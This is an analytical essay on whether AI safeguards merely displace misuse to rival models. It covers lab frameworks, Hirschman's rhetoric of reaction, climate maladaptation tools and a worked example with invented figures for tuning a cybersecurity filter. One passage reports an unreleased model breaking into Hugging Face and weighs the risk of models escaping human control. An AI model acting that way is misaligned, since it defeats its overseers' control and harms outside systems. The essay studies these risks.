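These policies depend on one another. Anthropic's commitment to delay, in the second row, holds only while every relevant competitor has strong protections, so it lapses if one of them relaxes. OpenAI's clause could then let OpenAI lower its own safeguards, as long as it stays somewhat stricter than the least careful company. Each company could defend its decision by pointing to the others.

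If every company followed OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter, standards could fall almost to the level of the least careful company but no further. But that level may be very low. Users can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, so staying "more protective" than its developer would require very little.

Meta's framework, published in February 2025, shows how two companies could each use the other's model as an excuse. It counts a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release models that are each good enough for the same attack, the attack could still happen if one of the models didn't exist, so neither would count as a critical risk. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have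 been enough. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold every owner liable.

Developers can also raise their standards by adopting one another's practices. OpenAI modelled its reports on capabilities and safeguards partly on Anthropic's, and some of its criteria for which dangers to track came from Meta. GovAI notes that such voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A safeguard that stops few attackers today may therefore be worth keeping if it makes a later rule for all developers more likely. This benefit is hard to measure, and a developer could use it to defend almost any safeguard, so it should count only when there is some sign that other companies or lawmakers are following.

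A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of the problem. In September 2026, OpenAI called for shared standards, including on when development should slow or stop, and in November it proposed a starting point for them in *People must remain in control of the future*. But a standard that binds only the leading American companies would not bind the developers of Chinese open-weight models, which are often the models users would switch to.

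### When would relaxing a safeguard leave the total risk unchanged?

Before a company uses a competitor's weak safeguards to justify relaxing its own, it has to establish how capable the competitor's model is and how well its developer protects it. Both are hard to judge from outside, and even a developer may be unsure how capable its own model is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold for stronger protections. Competitors may also exaggerate what their models can do and keep some of their safeguards secret. A company under commercial pressure has a reason to overestimate the danger of a rival's model, because that would justify relaxing its own safeguards.

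Even with perfect information, the total risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues question the first two conditions and consider the third unlikely to hold. A would-be attacker may know only the most famous chatbots, and two models with different strengths may be more dangerous together than either alone. The brief does not measure how often these conditions fail, but the evidence from website bans and crime prevention also suggests that many people do not switch.

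Substitutes also tend to arrive months later and be harder to use. The argument for relaxing a safeguard does not apply until a real equivalent exists. A safeguard can therefore delay misuse, which helps most if defenders use the time to prepare.

Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk in terms of intentional misuse. The argument for relaxing a safeguard because a rival offers the same capability is much weaker for accidents, because the people harmed did not go looking for a dangerous model. Suppose a rival's chatbot has a million users and gives one in 100,000 of them dangerous medical advice, so it endangers ten people. If a company with 100 million users relaxed its safeguards to the same standard, it would endanger another 1,000.

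The argument for relaxing a safeguard is weaker still for models that cause harm on their own. If one badly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same chance nearly doubles the risk that at least one escapes. Google's framework is consistent with this. Google considers other companies' safeguards when it assesses misuse, but does not list them as a factor when it decides whether its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough.

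OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 after a failure of this kind, in which one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in would have been no less harmful if other developers had equally capable models. Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A leading developer can therefore slow down, at least briefly, without waiting for its main competitor to do the same. However, a short pause is weak evidence about whether a company would lose its lead during a long one.

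### Futility, perversity and jeopardy

Three common arguments against reform have versions that apply to AI safeguards. The economist Albert Hirschman described them in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) and traced their use back to the French Revolution. The futility argument is that a reform will change nothing. The perversity argument is that it will worsen the problem it is supposed to solve, as when critics of poor relief claimed that it created more poverty by making people idle. The jeopardy argument is that it will endanger something valuable that society has already achieved.

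| Argument | Version for an AI safeguard | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Futility | Blocked users will get the same help elsewhere | Nearly all the blocked harm reappears, at about the same severity |
| Perversity | Blocked users will move to a service that nobody monitors and do more damage | The displaced harm is greater than the harm the safeguard blocks |
| Jeopardy | Careful companies will lose their lead, and with it their safety research | The safeguard would cost them the lead, and losing it would do more harm than the safeguard prevents |

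People can make any of these arguments with a plausible story and no evidence. For example, a critic may go from saying that attackers could switch models to saying that they will. Hirschman pointed out that futility and perversity also contradict each other, since a reform cannot both change nothing and make things much worse. In the earlier formula for net reduction in harm, futility means that the displaced harm roughly equals the blocked harm, and perversity means that it is greater. A critic who claims both about the same safeguard probably hasn't measured the displaced harm.

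Anthropic's case against pausing alone combines a jeopardy argument, that responsible developers would lose influence, with a perversity argument, that the world could become less safe. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". Preparing for it is reasonable, but the argument is a forecast by a company that would benefit if others accepted it.

A displacement claim can fit one of Hirschman's arguments and still be true, and Hirschman did not deny that reforms sometimes backfire. Many members of Reddit's banned QAnon forum did move to Voat, and a length penalty did make a small language model less accurate and more confident. Hirschman also found that reformers have stock arguments, such as the assumption that one reform will always strengthen another. A developer who assumes that every new filter adds to the protection of the last is making the same kind of argument,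 and needs evidence as much as a critic who claims that a safeguard displaces risk.

### What evidence should a displacement claim supply?

Suppose a developer argues that it should let its model write exploits for anyone who asks, since attackers can already use the open-weight model GLM-5.3. This kind of argument should first name a specific model that attackers could use instead, as this one does, not just say that other models exist. GLM-5.3 is a credible alternative because it is nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview and its safeguards are easy to bypass.

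The developer should then estimate what share of the blocked attackers would move there, with separate ranges for professionals and amateurs, and explain where the figures come from. None of the three companies' frameworks requires this estimate, but without it a company can hardly judge whether relaxing a safeguard would increase the overall risk of misuse.

The third piece of evidence is how much damage attackers do with the substitute compared with what they would have done with the original. If 40% of the blocked harm moved to the substitute and became 1.2 times as severe, harm equal to 48% of the original would reappear. The safeguard would still reduce total harm by 52%, which the developer would have to weigh against the burden on legitimate users.

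Finally, the developer should compare removing the safeguard with improving it. If the block mainly hurts people who defend computer systems, the developer could give vetted defenders access, or block only the requests that attackers are most likely to make. A safeguard's bad design is a good reason to replace it with one of these measures, but a much weaker reason to let everyone use the model to write exploits.

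## How can displacement be anticipated before a measure is introduced?

According to Schipper's *Catching Maladaptation Before it Happens*, researchers usually discover maladaptation after a project is finished, when it is too late to do much about it. In Fiji, for instance, the designers of a seawall left no way for rainwater to drain from the land behind it, so the wall flooded the settlement it was supposed to protect. Someone who asked where the rain would go could have foreseen this. Climate researchers have turned such mistakes into questions that planners can ask before they build, and many also apply to AI safety measures.

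### Scoring a measure's side effects

Reckien, Magnan and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the continuum between adaptation and maladaptation*, propose six criteria for scoring adaptation measures. Three concern whole systems, covering ecosystems, greenhouse gas emissions, and whether the measure changes society more deeply than tackling a single risk would. The other three concern groups who often lose out, namely people on low incomes, women and girls, and marginalised ethnic groups. On each criterion, a measure scores 1 if it does harm, 2 if its effect is neutral or unclear, 3 for a moderate benefit and 4 for a large one. The overall score is the unweighted average. Assessors also estimate how many people the measure could help, but this does not affect the score.

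Reckien and colleagues applied the criteria to 24 kinds of adaptation, using case studies from a database of 2,032 articles. The table gives some of the results.

| Type of adaptation | Average score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Changing diets and wasting less food | 3.2 | Lower emissions, better health |
| Social safety nets | 2.8 | Strong evidence of benefits to women and people on low incomes |
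| Restoring nature | 2.8 | Healthier ecosystems that store carbon, though the benefits are unevenly shared |
| All 24 types | 2.3 | |
| Adjusting coastal buildings to rising seas | 1.7 | Small changes that tend to help households headed by women less |
| Insurance | 1.4 | Excludes many poor people and encourages others to carry on as before |
| Seawalls and other coastal infrastructure | 1.0 | Erosion elsewhere, high emissions, priority for wealthy areas |

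Only five of the 24 types scored below 2, and Reckien and colleagues conclude that adaptation has done slightly more good than harm. This conclusion is doubtful because the scale has two grades of benefit but only one of harm. A dam that ruins a fishing village and one that deprives it of one day's catch would both score 1. If the first dam also scored 4 for helping another group, its average would be 2.5, above the neutral score of 2.

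The low score for seawalls also does not show that they do more harm than good. None of the six criteria covers everyone a wall protects, so saving a large city raises a wall's score only through the effects on ecosystems and on the three disadvantaged groups. Missing evidence can also distort the scores, because Reckien and colleagues leave gaps in the evidence out of the averages. They found little evidence on how changes of diet affect disadvantaged groups, so the score for changes of diet, which is the highest, depends mostly on the other criteria.

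The separate scores are therefore more useful than the average. Reckien and colleagues advise planners to focus on the criteria where a measure scores badly. An AI developer could do the same by asking which group a filter treats worst.

### Three checklists

Magnan and colleagues describe three sets of guidelines that planners can use when designing a measure. The Pathways framework turns Barnett and O'Neill's five types of maladaptation into instructions to avoid raising emissions, treat people fairly, avoid high costs, strengthen people's incentives to adapt, and keep the measure flexible.

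The Precautionary framework comes from a 2009 paper by Stéphane Hallegatte, who argued that planners should prefer the option that works acceptably across the widest range of futures over the best choice under one forecast. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Hallegatte's principle | Climate example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Choose measures that help whatever happens | Repair leaking water pipes | Repair software flaws, which helps whichever model attackers use |
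| Prefer measures that can be reversed | Be cautious about building on low-lying coasts | Restrict a model at first, since nobody can recall published weights |
| Add a safety margin where it is cheap | Build drains larger than the forecast requires | Store more records of suspected attacks than investigators currently need |
| Consider measures other than engineering | Set up early warning systems | Train bank staff to recognise fraudulent emails |
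| Shorten the period a decision covers | Plant trees that mature sooner | Give a new filter an expiry date |
| Check how measures affect one another | Check whether a flood defence raises emissions | Check whether a filter blocks defenders whom another programme is trying to help |

Magnan and colleagues dispute the advice to shorten the period a decision covers, because a shorter period could encourage planners to ignore later harm. An expiry date on a filter avoids this problem only if somebody checks for delayed harm before renewing the filter.

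Magnan's Assessment framework for coasts has 11 guidelines. Five concern the environment: avoid damage on the site, avoid moving pressure elsewhere, preserve natural defences such as dunes, allow for uncertainty, and put adaptation ahead of cutting emissions. Three concern the community: start from local values, use local knowledge, and teach skills it can acquire. The last three are to reduce inequality, diversify livelihoods, and avoid investing in work that climate change will soon make obsolete. A project that follows more of the guidelines is supposed to have a lower risk of maladaptation.

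Counting how many guidelines a measure meets can be misleading, however. A coastal barrier that traps sand and erodes the next beach could meet ten of the 11 and still do serious harm. The frameworks also differ on insurance. Hallegatte lists it among the promising alternatives to engineering, but it has the second-lowest score in the review by Reckien and colleagues. Both assessments could be right, because insurance is easier to change than a seawall but may still exclude the poor.

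Magnan and colleagues identified four dimensions of maladaptation, of which the checklists cover space least well. Only 12 of the 22 guidelines address it, compared with 19 for process, the best-covered dimension. An AI developer who copied the checklists would therefore need to add questions about where blocked users go.

### From a checklist to a redesign

*How to avoid the risk of maladaptation?* (Higuera Roa, Walz and Nehren, 2025) reviews 86 documents and proposes a five-step method for both finding and fixing problems, which a checklist may not do. Planners trace what the project is connected to, list the harm it might do, look for the causes, decide whether the design is maladaptive, and change it if it is. They then repeat the analysis on the new design.

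The paper's hypothetical example is a coastal defence on an island. Tracing currents and sediment movement shows that the project could affect coral reefs, mangroves, fishing, tourism and neighbouring islands. The likely harms include lost habitat and worse access to the beach. One cause is funding that rewards quick results. The planners first add mangrove and dune restoration and consult the people affected. In a later round, they replace the solid design with permeable walls and artificial reefs, which disturb the sediment less.

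Higuera Roa and colleagues would not call a project maladaptive if it is the best reasonable option, even if it does some harm. The comparison must include doing nothing. This is sensible because every measure has drawbacks, but it means the judgment depends on which alternatives the planners considered. A developer who compares a strict filter only with no filter may approve it even though a third option would be much better.

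### Deciding in advance when to change course

Planners can't foresee every harm, so they also need a way to respond when one appears. Adaptation pathways are plans that start with one measure and specify which signals will prompt a switch to another. They are different from the Pathways framework.

*Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) explains that the adaptive pathways approach arose in the Netherlands after new climate scenarios forced officials to rewrite existing plans. Researchers began asking what conditions, such as a particular sea level, would make a measure inadequate, instead of trying to predict the year that would happen. If the sea rises faster than expected, the next step comes sooner, but the plan still applies.

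Planners have to act before a measure fails, because its replacement takes time to build. Auckland Council therefore distinguishes the threshold at which damage occurs from an earlier trigger for action. Suppose a coastal road becomes unusable if it floods more than ten times a year. If the annual number of floods rises by one every two years and a new road takes six years to build, the council should start building when the road floods seven times a year.

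The best-known working example is the plan for London and the Thames Estuary. One of its thresholds is an average of 50 Thames Barrier closures a year, according to Climate London's *APSP Fact sheet 4 Options Thresholds* (2021). The barrier is a set of movable gates that protects London from high tides. According to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check indicators such as population, habitats and flood defences every five years and update the plan every ten.

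After the first full review, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for improving defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. It moved the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the barrier from 2050 to 2040, so that the new defences could be working by 2070. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but their advantage over the others had shrunk, so the agency kept all of them open. It also corrected its forecast of tidal habitat loss by 2105 from 1,200 hectares to 598. Anyone who had judged the plan on the original forecast would have overestimated this side effect by a factor of two.

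Marjolijn Haasnoot, who helped develop the adaptation pathways approach, says in Maven's Notebook's *Using an adaptation pathways approach to explore the solution space* (2024) that it is no "silver bullet" and suits decisions with large uncertainty and long-term effects. A developer can change a chatbot filter quickly and so does not need to plan a sequence of measures to 2070. But the developer may take months to find out that a filter is doing harm, and has to allow for that delay when setting the trigger, as a council allows for building time.

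### Does screening prevent harm?

No study appears to have compared projects screened for maladaptation with similar unscreened projects. Higuera Roa and colleagues illustrate each step of their method with published studies and ask others to test the method. Their examples show that the steps are practical, but not that the whole method prevents harm.

The evidence for adaptation pathways is also limited. Haasnoot and colleagues analysed 238 papers in depth and found that the approach was spreading from theory into practice. They judged whether it had improved decisions mostly from their own experience and planning documents. The Thames plan shows that a scheduled review can change what a government does, but nobody can yet tell whether London will suffer less damage as a result.

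Evidence is lacking partly because planners rarely see how their projects turn out. Schipper describes a study in which Bertana and colleagues interviewed 22 people working on climate adaptation. None had taken part in every stage of a project, from the first idea to the final evaluation. Bertana and colleagues also warn that development agencies often replace detailed local accounts with misleading indicators. A checklist could make this worse if staff fill it in to get a project approved.

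Funders have started using such tools anyway. IDB Invest, which finances private companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, has published a framework for preventing maladaptation and a checklist of questions for its project teams. This is reasonable because asking questions costs far less than building the wrong seawall. But the case for screening still depends on plausibility and on examples of foreseeable harm.

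### Seven steps for an AI safety measure

The table adapts the climate tools to AI. The steps are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a set.

| Step | What the developer should find out | Closest climate tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the affected groups | Who uses the system, who depends on those users, and who could become a victim elsewhere | The criteria of Reckien and colleagues for disadvantaged groups |
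| 2. Name likely substitutes | Which specific services or models blocked users could turn to, and how careful those providers are | The guideline against moving pressure elsewhere |
| 3. Measure false positives by group | How often the measure blocks legitimate requests from each group | The same criteria for disadvantaged groups |
| 4. Track faults the measure does not target | Whether answers become vaguer, less accurate or more misleading | The list of possible harms in Higuera Roa and colleagues' method |
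| 5. Introduce it in stages with a comparison group | What changes because of the measure, and what would have changed anyway | Hallegatte's preference for reversible measures |
| 6. Watch other platforms | Whether misuse rises there after the measure starts | The wider boundaries in Higuera Roa and colleagues' method |
| 7. Set a date and a threshold for revision | What result would lead the developer to change the measure, and to what | Adaptation pathways |

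AI developers have an advantage over climate planners in the fifth step. A provider can apply a filter to a random tenth of its accounts and compare them with the rest, which a city cannot do with a seawall. For a change in training, the comparison should use the retrained model's own answers, because tests on a fixed set of answers can miss new faults.

### An example: tightening a security filter

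Suppose a provider wants to stop its chatbot from helping people break into computers. Its current filter lets through more than half of attackers' questions, so its engineers have built a stricter one. Before using it to block anything, they run it on a month of real traffic and record what it would have blocked. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Questions per month | Blocked by the current filter | Blocked by the stricter filter | Extra questions blocked |
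|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff at large organisations | 40,000 | 2% | 7% | 2,000 |
| Technicians at small organisations and volunteers who maintain free software | 10,000 | 5% | 25% | 2,000 |
| Students and hobbyists | 48,000 | 1% | 6% | 2,400 |
| Attackers | 2,000 | 40% | 90% | 1,000 |

The stricter filter would block about 8% of all legitimate questions, but a quarter of those from technicians and volunteers. A provider that checked only the average might find it acceptable, so it has to sample each group separately. With 300 legitimate questions from technicians and volunteers, it could estimate their block rate to within about five percentage points. A random sample of 300 legitimate questions from all users would include only about 31 from this group, and the estimate could be off by 15 points.

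The engineers next identify the likely substitutes: an open-weight model that is nearly as capable and a rival service that keeps no records of misuse. They guess that half of the blocked harm would reappear with these substitutes and be 1.2 times as severe, since nobody would be watching for it.

One unit is the average harm from answering one attacker's question. Blocking 1,000 more of these questions prevents 1,000 units of harm on the provider's own service, but 600 units reappear elsewhere. The provider also has to judge how much danger it creates by wrongly blocking other users' questions. It assumes that it takes 50 wrongly blocked questions from large organisations to cause one unit of harm, because their staff have other tools, but only five from technicians and volunteers. Students and hobbyists lose time, but the provider counts that as inconvenience, not added risk.

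On these assumptions, the mistakes cause 40 units of harm to large organisations and 400 to technicians and volunteers. The stricter filter therefore prevents 1,000 units of harm but causes or displaces 1,040. Total harm rises slightly, although the provider would see a large fall in misuse in its own records.

### Redesigning the filter

The provider could keep the stricter filter for most people and let verified defenders use the current one. Suppose people who pass the checks send 90% of the questions from large organisations and 60% of those from technicians and volunteers. The extra mistakes cause 4 units of harm for large organisations and 160 for the others. A few attackers obtain verified accounts by fraud, so the filter stops 950 extra questions from attackers instead of 1,000, and 570 units of harm reappear elsewhere. The redesigned measure prevents 950 units of harm and causes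 or displaces 734, a net reduction of 216 a month.

The guess that half the harm would reappear may be badly wrong, so the provider should see how each design performs under other assumptions.

| Share of blocked harm that reappears elsewhere | Net reduction: stricter filter for everyone | Net reduction: with verified access |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 558 |
| 50% | −40 | 216 |
| 80% | −400 | −126 |

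Verified access does better in every row, so the provider can choose it without knowing the true share. Hallegatte recommends this kind of robust choice. But if substitutes become good enough for 80% of the harm to reappear, even the redesigned filter does more harm than good.

Almost all the remaining burden falls on technicians and volunteers who have not passed the checks. The provider could let hospital associations and software foundations vouch for their members. If 80% of technicians' and volunteers' questions then came from verified people, up from 60%, the net reduction at a displaced share of 50% would rise from 216 to 296. Improving the checks might therefore be a better use of the engineers' time than making the filter stricter.

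### Introducing the filter

The provider first applies the new filter to a random tenth of its accounts and compares them with the rest for four weeks. The comparison will show whether the silent test predicted the mistakes correctly and reveal side effects that the test could not, such as users splitting a question into harmless-looking parts. To check for untargeted faults, reviewers compare the security advice given to both groups, without knowing which filter was in use. If the chatbot's suggested repairs work less often under the new filter, the filter may be blocking details that defenders need.

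The provider will learn little from the trial about displacement to other platforms. With the new filter in a tenth of the accounts, only about 100 more questions from attackers would be blocked, and if half of those reappeared across several services, the increase would be impossible to notice. Some blocked attackers will also open new accounts, most of which will still have the old filter. The provider can look for displacement only after the full launch, when it can use the weighted displacement quotient to replace its original guess with an estimate.

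The last step is to decide what evidence would change the provider's mind about the filter. With verified access as first designed, the filter stops being worthwhile when the displaced share reaches about 69%. If the share is rising by five percentage points a month and takes two months to estimate, the provider should act on any estimate of 59% or more, because the true share may have reached 69% by the time the estimate arrives. It should also review the filter every three months in case the estimates are wrong or missing.

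The provider should also decide in advance how it will respond if the trigger is reached. It might limit the stricter filter to requests for working attack programs and spend more on helping maintainers repair flaws. Committing to this in writing would make it harder for the provider to relax the filter merely because customers complained, or to keep a useless filter because it looked responsible.

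### When is screening too slow or too costly?

Several of these numbers would be hard to get. A provider cannot read its rivals' records, and sorting its own users into groups requires learning who they are. A technician may not want to tell a chatbot company where they work. The provider could instead recruit volunteers from each group to share their questions, though volunteers may not be typical. Rival companies could send monthly totals to an independent body without handing over conversations.

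The result can also depend on a value that the provider has to guess because no data will settle it. In the example, the stricter filter for everyone fails because the provider counts each blocked question from a technician or volunteer as 0.2 units of harm. It would pass at any value below 0.18. A team that wants to launch the filter could easily persuade itself that 0.15 is more realistic. The provider should therefore choose the value before it sees the results, ideally after asking some technicians what happens when the chatbot refuses them.

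Checking the samples takes comparatively little time. If two specialists each spent five minutes per question on 300 questions from each of the three legitimate groups, they would need 150 hours in total. A large company can easily spare that time, but a small team that publishes a free model may not be able to. Such a team could still name the likely substitutes and set a review date, which would take an afternoon.

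Speed is a bigger problem. The Thames plan can go five years between checks, but the best open-weight models have recently been only about four months behind the best closed ones. A month of silent testing followed by a month-long trial would use up half of that time, so the list of substitutes could be out of date before the filter is fully in place.

Waiting is especially harmful during an attack. Suppose a criminal campaign raises the number of attackers' questions from 2,000 to 10,000 a month, with everything else unchanged. The stricter filter for everyone would reduce harm by 1,560 units a month, and adding verified access would raise this to 1,736. If setting up verified access delayed the launch by a month, its extra benefit would take almost nine months to make up for the harm the filter could have prevented during the delay. The provider should launch the stricter filter immediately,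 with an early expiry date, and add verified access as soon as it is ready.

This works for a filter because the provider can withdraw it. Since published weights cannot be withdrawn, a developer who wants to release a model to help defenders in an emergency should do the screening first, or give those defenders access without publishing the weights.
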